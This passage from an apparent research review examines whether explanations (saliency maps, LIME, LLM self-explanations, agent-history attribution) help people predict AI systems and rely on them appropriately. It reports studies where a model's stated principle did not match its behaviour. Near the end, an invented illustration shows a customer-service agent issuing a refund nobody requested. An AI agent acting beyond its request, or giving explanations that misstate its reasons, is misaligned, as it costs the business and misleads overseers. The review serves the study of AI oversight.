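| Map made without the classifier | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Plain gradient | 66 | **85** | 60 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | **83** | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | **74** | **85** | 56 |
| Occlusion | **75** | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | **82** | 83 | 54 |

The improvement of about 20 points with Grad-CAM is strong evidence that saliency maps can help people predict a system. The test images were new and had no maps, so people must have learned a rule they could apply. No method helped with the foxes.

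Colin and colleagues looked for a reason and found that, unlike in the other two tasks, the regions highlighted in the fox images looked much the same in both categories. The fox maps were not noticeably less faithful or more complicated than the others. Methods that scored well on a standard faithfulness test were even among the least useful to people in the other two tasks.

An attribution map shows which part of an image matters to a classifier, but not which features of that part matter. If a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, the viewer can see that it's snow, but if it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier uses their length, shape or colour. Maps of Pong agents had the same weakness when they highlighted the opponent's paddle without showing how the agent used it.

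This explanation is convincing for the foxes, but the statistical support for it is weaker than you would expect from the number of maps, because all the comparisons come from three tasks that differ in many other ways. The leaves also look alike to a beginner, yet people evidently learned from the highlighted parts.

### When seeing the output is enough

Some systems' outputs already show people where to look. *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied an object detector, which draws a box around every vehicle it finds in a driving scene. The 68 participants took each of two tests before and after a training phase. In the forward test, they clicked on the vehicles they expected the detector to find and on anything they expected it to mistake for a vehicle. In the counterfactual test, they saw a detected vehicle partly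 covered by a patch of coloured noise and judged whether the detector's output would change.

During training, everyone saw the detector's hits, misses and false alarms on 32 images, and half the participants could also switch to saliency maps. Afterwards, people predicted more of the false alarms (p < .001) and judged the effect of the noise more accurately (p = .009), but those who had seen maps improved no more than those who hadn't. However, 34 people in each group may have been too few to detect a modest benefit from the maps. Practice may explain some of the overall improvement, because nobody took the tests twice without training in between.

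The participants' eye movements showed that they were already looking at the parts of the vehicles that influenced the detector's output. This may be why the maps added so little, since people could work out much of what the detector was doing from its boxes alone.

Neither group got better at telling which vehicles the detector would miss. Current maps usually highlight nothing for an object the system failed to detect, just as they were nearly blank for the missed cats and horses. After training, people stopped assuming that the detector would perform as they would, but their estimates of its performance became no more accurate.

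### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Explanations of a classifier's outputs on text and tables often reveal the output, a problem that Hase and Bansal designed their tests to avoid. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of an input, runs them through the classifier and fits a weighted sum to the results. People then see the weights for a few words or facts and the estimated probability of each answer, so they could read the output from the explanation.

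In the forward test, people saw explanations only for 16 study examples, which they couldn't look back at while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they could see the explanation of the original output while predicting the output for an edited input. Half the edits changed the output, so repeating the original output would be right 50% of the time.

The researchers compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a condition that almost guarantees the output, such as the presence of a certain word. A prototype explanation shows the most similar example that the classifier has stored. A decision-boundary explanation makes small edits to the input until the output changes. A composite explanation combines LIME with these three methods. The participants were 32 undergraduates, some of whom took two tests.

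The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw explanations. The first two columns and the last two divide the same answers in different ways.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
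| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold, LIME for income records (p = .014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032), are statistically significant, and even these are tentative. If none of the explanations had any effect, ten comparisons would still produce at least one p-value of .014 or lower about 13% of the time. The prototype method is also a separate classifier, so the people who saw prototypes were predicting a different program. Most of the other estimates have margins of error of 8 to 13 points either way, too wide to rule out a useful benefit.

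People gave LIME and the composite the highest ratings for showing why the system gave its answer. People who rated an explanation highly did not appear more likely to correctly predict the system's answer to the edited input.

### Two edited film reviews

Two of Hase and Bansal's test items show that the same kind of highlighting can help with one edit and mislead with another. In the first, the classifier had labeled this review positive: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two."

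LIME marked "funny" and "moment" as positive. These words and the starting value of the weighted sum added up to 1.04, and "sucks" subtracted 0.23, leaving about 0.81. The edit keeps both positive words and replaces "sucks" with "bothers". If "bothers" subtracts as much as "sucks" did, the total stays at 0.81, and if it subtracts nothing, the total rises to 1.04. Either way, the classifier should still label the review positive, and it did. Three of six people predicted this before seeing a LIME or prototype explanation, and five of six did afterwards.

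The second review was also positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The edit turned it into "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events."

This time LIME's starting value was 0.91, and each of the five words it listed had a weight below 0.04. The edit replaced three of those words. Someone doing the arithmetic would subtract their weights, get about 0.9 and confidently predict another positive label. The classifier labeled the edited review negative, presumably because of "devoid", which wasn't in the original review and so had no weight. Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive label, but that condition doesn't cover reviews without the word. Only 7 of 13 people predicted the label correctly after seeing explanations, and no method raised accuracy above its level before the explanations.

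In the first case, people could answer by imagining that a highlighted word had lost its effect. In the second, they needed to know what effect a new word would have. Deleting Pac-Man's pellet is like the first case, and moving it is like the second.

### Experienced users and maps that contain the answer

Perhaps people need more technical knowledge to use these maps. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited people with machine-learning experience for two tasks that engineers might face. In the first, participants compared two classifiers meant to detect buses and trains, one of which had been trained on the wrong photographs and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. They picked the classifier more likely to be right on each of 12 images and answered three questions about which to deploy. In the second task, they predicted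 whether blurring a large part of an image would change a classifier's answer.

Before each task, participants studied 32 examples. Some saw no maps, some saw maps only with the examples, and some saw them with the test questions too. The researchers used SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps, as well as artificial "oracle" maps drawn by a simple rule, so that most test images with the same correct answer had the same pattern of highlighting. Anyone who learned which pattern went with which answer could use the oracle maps to answer most of the questions.

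| Maps | Choosing a classifier | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No kind of map made a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The closest was SmoothGrad during the test, where people did worse at choosing a classifier (p = .010, with a threshold of .0083). But the published percentages are consistent with groups of only six or seven people, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of 10 points. Its most useful finding is that people interpreted the oracle's maps in widely varying ways and didn't work out the simple rule that encoded the answer in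 them.

In the blurring task, an answer of "no bus or train" tended to stay the same after blurring, and knowing this helps with about half the questions. In their written comments, 83% of the people without maps mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Even with so few participants, the gap is unlikely to be chance. Some people with Grad-CAM maps instead suggested theories about the vehicle's angle or streaks of similar colour. In the other task, the oracle maps seemed to help people notice that one classifier reported cars (42% mentioned it, compared with 17% without maps), but as with Anderson's reward bars, better descriptions didn't come with significantly better predictions.

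### When a language model explains itself

A language model can write out reasons for its answer, which might give people the "what" that a heat map lacks. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth tested this with 28 people and GPT-4, a model from 2023. Participants saw a general-knowledge question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, along with GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed version, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

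Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct answers in 700. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Over the same two phases, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. As in the Breakout survey, the explanations always came in the second phase, and this order may account for part of both increases.

The change in accuracy also depended on how the researchers changed the questions. When they used set linguistic rules, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact, accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points. When language models wrote the changed questions, it rose by 1 point at most and in one case fell by 2. The paper concludes that explanations help people predict the model, but these figures are stronger evidence that people feel helped than that they predict the model better.

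The participants' notes show that an explanation did help when it stated a criterion that the changed question also depended on, because people could apply the criterion directly. For example, one explanation mentioned a US programme that provides school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used it to work out the answer to a question about which students are guaranteed lunch.

Other explanations contained a persuasive detail that didn't decide the answer. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that it would judge police officers to be in danger. The paper cites this as an example of people abandoning a correct prediction after reading an explanation. In a third kind of case, the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed. GPT-4 had said that something was possible "if all conditions align", and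 the participant couldn't tell whether its answer would be the same under the new conditions.

### Highlighted sentences against written reasons

Hong and Roth also had two AI judges, a weaker and a stronger language model, make the same kind of prediction. Averaged over three explained models, explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by 30 to 32 points and the stronger judge's by 15 to 16. The judges first had to decide whether the answer could be inferred, so part of their gain may have come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People gained only about 2 points from explanations, so using only AI judges would have shown a much larger benefit than people got.

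That makes their follow-up study harder to interpret, because it had no human participants. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares attribution explanations put into words with the reasons a model gives for its own answers. Three small language models answered questions about short passages. An attribution method found the parts of the passage that most influenced each answer, and a template listed them after a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage, first without the explanation and then with it.

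The table shows by how many percentage points each explanation raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer. The ranges cover the three models.

| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Most influential words | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and its key words | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Attribution result rewritten by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
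| Reasons written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Isolated words were useless here, and a whole sentence was much better, which seems plausible for human readers too. Rewriting the attribution result in more natural language removed most of the benefit, although an interface designer might expect it to help because the rewritten version reads better.

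But step-by-step reasoning about a passage can also help a reader answer other questions about the passage, whichever model wrote the reasoning. In the paper's example of a successful explanation, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which nearly answers the question. To see how much such information contributed, the researchers had GPT-5-mini predict one model's answers using a different model's reasoning. Llama's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points when the target was Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points when the target was another model, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

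Another experiment gives some evidence that the rest is more than leaked answers. The researchers trained small models to imitate each question-answering model, with or without its explanations as extra training material, and then tested them without explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped the small models. Attribution explanations, which had appeared to help GPT-5-mini, did not.

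### How much comes from self-knowledge

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that models' explanations of their own answers are informative. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases were real records, such as a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may leave, and the two records in a pair differed in at most two facts. Five other language models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing its explanation of its answer to the first.

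The study reports each gain as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A predictor that is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them has gained 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. By this measure, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Accuracy itself rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

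Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. For the top GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. In all five families, the replacement explanations kept between 88% and 95% of the gain. The models' own explanations were consistently better, so they seem to contain some information specific to the model. But most of the gain comes from reasons that any capable model might give for the same answer. Such reasons may help least when a model behaves differently from other models, which is when an operator would most want to anticipate it.

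For between 5% and 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, which the average doesn't show. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A person who believed the stated principle would have confidently predicted that it would continue again.

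*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical about self-explanations in general. It argues that they are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit them, partly because a model can give different answers and reasons each time it runs. This randomness limits how predictable a model can be. Mayne and colleagues calculated that even a predictor that always knew the most likely answer of one model, Qwen3-32B, would have achieved a gain of only 77.8%. The explanations achieved 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

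### AI stand-ins can bypass the explanation

Language models are cheap substitutes for human participants, but they are often too good at the task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict the outputs of text classifiers using three kinds of explanation: influential words, written reasons and lists of the concepts the classifier had learned. Explanations improved the predictions of three of the models only slightly. The fourth, which was the least accurate at predicting the classifiers, showed the reverse pattern.

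The researchers suspected that the simulators were classifying the texts themselves. To check, they gave a simulator only the task description and the names of the categories, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. It still predicted the classifier's output correctly more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the right answer would score only 50%. To reach 70%, a simulator had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were difficult for both systems.

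Adding explanations, or replacing a good explanation with a poor one, left most predictions unchanged. One task was to use short biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method described the dentist category with terms such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another offered only academic words, such as "Professor" and "Faculty", as evidence against it. Both led to the same score, 71.2%. Explanations made a clearer difference on the harder task of telling apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

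An earlier remedy was to hide the category names, so that the simulator had to predict "Class_0" or "Class_1" and couldn't rely on prior knowledge about surgeons. Poché's group showed that this creates a new problem. They invented an explanation that only names the category, for example by linking Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier recognises a surgeon, but it scored higher than every genuine concept explanation because the simulator could use it to translate the labels and go back to doing the task itself.

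The simulators in these experiments were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and didn't reason step by step before answering. Larger models might attend more to explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task directly.

Studies that use a simulator instead of people can therefore underrate or overrate an explanation. They can underrate a good explanation if the simulator already knows the task, and overrate an uninformative one if it helps the simulator solve the task or decode the labels. The comparison of sentences, words and written reasons could have overrated explanations, because GPT-5-mini could use them as a guide to the passage. Mayne's predictors were less able to use explanations this way, since the paired records were nearly identical. But the borrowed explanations also improved their predictions, so a gain in prediction need not come from information about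 the model being predicted.

Im and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a trained AI simulator and human participants gave similar results, including a clear benefit from LIME. However, one of the simulator's tasks was an artificial problem with only two variables, so there was little outside knowledge to draw on.

Poché and colleagues recommend testing with more of the classifier's mistakes, using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, reporting results for several simulators separately, and always including an empty explanation that reveals the labels. If the empty explanation scores highest, the ranking of the others means little. These controls would make automated tests much better at screening out poor explanations before a study with people, but they wouldn't have revealed that Hong and Roth's participants became far more confident while barely improving.

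## Whether explanations make people rely on AI only when it is right

Many people who use an AI system receive its output as advice, so they have to decide whether to follow it but never have to predict it. An explanation could help by exposing bad advice, but it could also just make all of the advice more convincing.

### How more trust can lead to more mistakes

Suppose an AI advises someone on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right about 70 of them. In this invented example, explanations make the person more willing to accept its advice:

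| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 70 | 63 | 67 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 30 | 12 | 24 |
| All advice accepted | 75 | 91 |
| Correct decisions | 81 | 73 |

The person gains 4 correct decisions by accepting more right advice and loses 12 by accepting more wrong advice. A questionnaire would probably show higher trust, which the designer might count as a success.

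More trust can also raise accuracy for an uninteresting reason. If p is the AI's accuracy, a is the share of right advice the person accepts and b is the share of wrong advice they accept, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If p is 0.7 and an explanation raises both a and b by 10 percentage points, accuracy rises by 7 − 3 = 4 points. This gain comes only from deferring more often to an AI that is usually right.

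This is a problem for some early evidence in favour of explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier studies found explanations improved decisions only in settings where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. In those settings, anything that makes people defer more will help. They therefore ran studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this benefit. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

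### Predicting apartment prices

Someone who can predict a model might be expected to know when to follow it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a model. They always saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The simplest version of the model used only two of them:

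price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Unlike a saliency map, these workings were the entire model. Some people saw them and others saw only the resulting price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts or all eight. They chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so that only the presentation differed.

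The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, the people with a model saw 12 new apartments. For each one, they predicted the price the model would estimate, saw the model's estimate, and then gave their own estimate of the real price.

People who saw the workings of the two-fact model predicted its prices much better than everyone else (p < .001). Those who saw the workings of the eight-fact model predicted its prices worst, so showing the workings helped only with the simpler model.

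Being better able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. On ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple, visible model strayed from its prices about as much as people who saw an eight-fact model whose workings were hidden (p = .5). The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate on average than any group's own estimates. People said they were slightly more confident in the simple, visible model, but they did not follow it more closely, and the second experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

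### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The last two apartments were chosen so that the model would misprice them. The researchers made up one of them, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-fact model priced it at about $1.5 million, which was $1,050,000 for the bathrooms plus $726,000 for the area, minus $260,000. A third bathroom is worth little in a home with one bedroom, but the model added $350,000 for it.

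People who saw the model's workings had this figure on their screens, yet they corrected the model less than people who saw only its predicted price (p = .003). The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels (p < .001).

The other trap was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000. The two-fact model priced it at $1,190,000. Seeing how the model worked had no significant effect on how far people moved from its price, although people who saw this gave less accurate estimates. People who had no model gave the most accurate estimates.

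If you can see how the model works, you can calculate that it will price the apartment at $1.5 million, but that doesn't tell you what the apartment is worth. This could explain why seeing the workings didn't improve people's own estimates, but not why it made them worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible reasons. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People's predictions of the model's price were still on the screen when they gave their own estimates. Those who didn't see the workings had often predicted too low a price, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout, so anchoring would have kept their own estimates lower. The other possible reason was that all the numbers distracted people from noticing the layout.

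In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's price:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a model price of $1,500,000 and settles on $1,200,000 has moved halfway to the model's price, so their weight of advice is 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the simple model with visible workings as for the eight-fact model with hidden workings (p = .205). This time, people who saw the workings were no worse at correcting the model's prices for unusual apartments, perhaps because they had already thought about each apartment themselves.

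The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the step in which people predicted the model's price. Seeing the model's workings still made people worse at correcting its mistakes (p < .001), so anchoring on that prediction can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message made people correct the model more, and among those who saw it, people shown the workings were no longer significantly worse at correcting mistakes. This supports the distraction theory, but the p-value for one of the two unusual apartments was .101, so seeing the workings may still have done some harm.

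The traps all involved too many bathrooms, so it's unclear how well the result extends to other kinds of mistakes. The researchers used the model's workings to design the traps, so someone looking for the flaw could find it there. The same display may therefore help engineers look for failures, even though it distracts people trying to price an apartment.

### Accepting or rejecting an image label

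Heat maps have a similar record. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 non-experts photographs, each with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw many kinds of objects and animals from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and others saw only dogs. Extremal Perturbation, like Grad-CAM, is an attribution method. The "main object" map is a control made without the classifier, like the one in Colin's experiment.

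| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| "Main object" map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The attribution maps barely changed people's accuracy on ImageNet, and the Extremal Perturbation maps made people significantly less accurate on dog breeds. The labels were wrong for two-thirds of the images, and the researchers had subtly altered half of those images to fool the classifier. Rejecting every label would have been right about 67% of the time, and people judging dog breeds did worse than that with every display.

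The heat maps look better when the altered images are excluded and the rest are weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, the classifier alone, using a confidence cut-off to accept or reject its own labels, was then right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only its confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heat maps up to 88.8%. But people with the "main object" map also beat the classifier alone by at least 6 points, so some of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from what the maps showed about the classifier. With dogs, people who saw confidence scores did worse than the classifier alone, whether or not they also had a heat map.

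Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether standard automatic scores for heat maps, which are higher when the highlighting falls on the labeled object, predict which maps help people. The scores' correlations with people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, so a developer could learn little from them about how much a method helps users.

### Ratings and trust

Other types of explanation might work better than highlighting. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven types against giving no explanation. Their 286 participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about them, with suggestions from a virtual agent that was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions. One group saw attribution scores for the details in the description. Another read a counterfactual explanation, which described how the situation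 would have to change for the second most likely answer to become the most likely. The other types included decision trees, similar cases and the probability of each answer.

The type of explanation had no significant effect on people's accuracy, their trust or how often they accepted right or wrong suggestions. It did affect how highly they rated the explanations. On a questionnaire with a maximum score of 210, counterfactuals averaged 177, attribution scores 167, no explanation 158 and a table of probabilities 145.

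With about 36 people per group, the study could have missed modest differences in accuracy. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand and made them support the agent's suggestion even when it was wrong, so the explanations gave people little help in spotting errors. Still, people's ratings of the explanations correlated more strongly with their trust in the agent (0.56) than with the number of questions they got right (0.15).

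Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the differences in trust. The results varied so much that, based on the spread the paper reports, the true correlation would be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4 in most settings. Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations improve decisions, because the analysis covers only trust.

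People may also trust an AI more just because it gives an explanation. Psychologists call an explanation placebic if it has the form of a reason but no useful content. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a small 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebic explanations from a nutrition app increased trust about as much as real ones.

In their own experiment, Shymanski and colleagues taught people two chess tactics through practice puzzles with recommended moves. One group read placebic explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous." Another read useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." A third group got only the moves. Everyone then solved new puzzles without help, and the researchers scored each attempt as

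score = 1 / √(number of moves × seconds taken)

so that quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest. The useful explanations led to an average score of 0.129, compared with 0.102 for the placebic ones (p = .024) and 0.110 for none, though the last comparison was not significant. People's satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did their ratings of how much the explanations explained.

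This is good support for using placebic explanations as a comparison, since ratings alone would not have separated the useful explanations from the empty ones. The paper also makes the broader claim that almost any explanation makes people more satisfied, but people who got no explanation were just as satisfied. The difference in scores is tentative because the researchers discarded 163 of 371 test attempts, mostly for being unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, and the remaining 208 came from only 70 people. The experiment tested what people learned about chess, not whether they could recognise bad advice.

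### Asking the AI to explain itself in a chat

People might use explanations better if they could ask for the ones they wanted. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people deciding whether loan applicants were creditworthy. For each of ten applications, people made a decision, saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their decision.

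One group saw only the advice. A second could browse five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including attribution scores and counterfactuals. Two groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat. For one of these groups, the chat also referred to the facts the person had relied on. The last group could type questions to GPT-4, which chose suitable explanations and put them into words.

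Because each decision had only two possible answers, the published averages are enough to estimate how often people accepted right and wrong advice:

| Explanations | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 70% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 90% | 87% | 67% |
| Scripted chat using the person's reasons | 85% | 85% | 64% |
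| GPT-4 chat | 87% | 93% | 63% |

People could barely tell right advice from wrong even without explanations, and with explanations they accepted more of both. By these estimates, the people chatting with GPT-4 accepted wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .059), and every group would have been more accurate if it had accepted all the advice, which was right 70% of the time.

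These percentages include cases where the person already agreed with the AI, which reveal little about its influence. Raees and Papangelis describe two newer measures that count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI's advice is wrong. Ten of the 22 studies in their review use this approach.

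In the loan experiment, relative self-reliance was 57% without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 chat. People in the GPT-4 group therefore usually gave up a right answer when the AI disagreed. Relative AI reliance rose from 35% without explanations to 60% with the basic scripted chat, but the other increases were not significant.

People hadn't just skipped the explanations, since the GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study and the group without explanations spent 22. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, much like the misplaced confidence of people who studied saliency maps of Pac-Man agents. Of the groups with explanations, the GPT-4 group also had the weakest match between the facts people considered most important and the facts that drove the AI's advice. However, the GPT-4 chat was a later addition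 to the planned experiment, and current models are much better. They might point out weak advice more often, or be even more persuasive when the advice is wrong.

### When checking is cheaper than deciding

In some experiments, explanations did reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that this happened when explanations made checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task without the AI. Fok and Weld similarly argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify that the advice is right. For example, if an AI only names the correct exit from a large maze, you have to solve the maze to be sure. If it also draws the route, you can check whether the line crosses a wall.

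On this view, over-reliance can be a reasonable way to save effort. Suppose a wrong decision loses 10 points and the AI is wrong 30% of the time, so accepting all its answers loses an average of 3 points per decision. If doing the task yourself takes 5 points' worth of effort, accepting everything is the better choice. An explanation that lets you catch every mistake with 1 point of effort makes checking the best choice, but if checking takes 4 points of effort, accepting everything is still better.

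Many of the results were disappointing because the explanations didn't make the AI's answers easier to check. You can check the arithmetic behind an apartment's price, but you still have to judge what the apartment is worth. A heat map over a photo of a bird doesn't identify its species, and knowing which facts influenced an AI's loan decision isn't enough to know whether the applicant will repay. In Silva and colleagues' experiment, reading the explanation probably took about as much effort as answering the question.

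This account also fits some of the better results. The red message about the bathrooms told people exactly what to check. In Mercado's experiment, operators of unmanned vehicles could compare the agent's reasoning with information it didn't have. The labeling study, which showed people similar training images, is an especially good example. If the classifier wrongly labels a bird a lorikeet, anyone can see that the lorikeets in the examples have different colours. When it labels a dog as the wrong breed, the examples may look almost identical to the photograph, and only someone who knows dogs can tell them apart. As this account would suggest, the examples helped with ImageNet and hurt with dogs, although they helped with dogs too once the altered images were left out.

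The account is less helpful for explaining why explanations sometimes make people's decisions worse. People who saw the apartment model's workings missed more of its mistakes, and the loan applicants' explanations led people to abandon correct answers. If the only problem were the effort of checking, people could ignore the explanations and should do no worse than without them. Distraction and persuasion seem to be separate problems, which easier checking would not necessarily solve.

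Over-reliance also depends on the stakes. Raees and Papangelis note that people are less likely to over-rely on an AI when a mistake would have serious consequences, such as sending an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee, so their participants had no financial reason to check carefully. People spending their own money on an apartment might have considered the third bathroom more carefully. Most of the evidence has this weakness to some degree, since 20 of the 22 studies in the review used novices.

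The review also reports that cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer, improved appropriate reliance, while explanations based on input features had no effect in the studies it cites. The third apartment experiment is consistent with this, because seeing the model's workings did not harm people who had made their own estimates first. But forcing people to think takes time, and doing it for every decision would remove much of the reason for having an AI adviser.

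Researchers can also easily decide that an explanation was hard to check after learning that it didn't help. A stricter test would measure in advance how long people take to check each explanation and to do the task alone, then use the difference to predict which explanations will reduce over-reliance.

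## Explaining and checking language-model agents

A person checking an AI's loan advice has one answer to consider, but a language-model agent may take dozens of actions before it answers. It searches the web, reads files, stores notes in a memory and runs other programs, called tools. Every message and tool output adds to its history, and the model normally chooses its next action based on that whole history. An attribution explanation for an agent therefore scores messages, memories and tool outputs, or single sentences within them, rather than the pixels scored for an image model.

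### Replaying the history one item at a time

A language model assigns a probability to any text that might come next. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, use this to replay a finished run. They show the model the first item in the history and measure how probable the agent's recorded action, a, would have been at that point. Then they add the next item and measure again. The gain for item i is

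gᵢ = log p(a | items 1 to i) − log p(a | items 1 to i − 1)

Because of the logarithm, an item that makes the action ten times as probable always gains 2.3, whatever the probability was before.

In one of the paper's illustrations, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. With invented numbers, the replay might look like this:

| Item added | Probability of the refund | Gain |
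|---|---|---|
| The company's instructions | 0.001 | |
| The customer's question about the parcel | 0.01 | +2.30 |
| A memory about past refunds | 0.40 | +3.69 |
| A tracking result: the parcel arrives tomorrow | 0.30 | −0.29 |

The memory has the largest gain because it makes the refund 40 times as probable. The tracking result counts slightly against the refund, but not enough to stop it.

Next, the method scores each sentence s in the most influential items. Two tests compare probabilities, using the history up to and including the item that contains the sentence:

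Drop(s) = log p(a | history) − log p(a | history without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | history)

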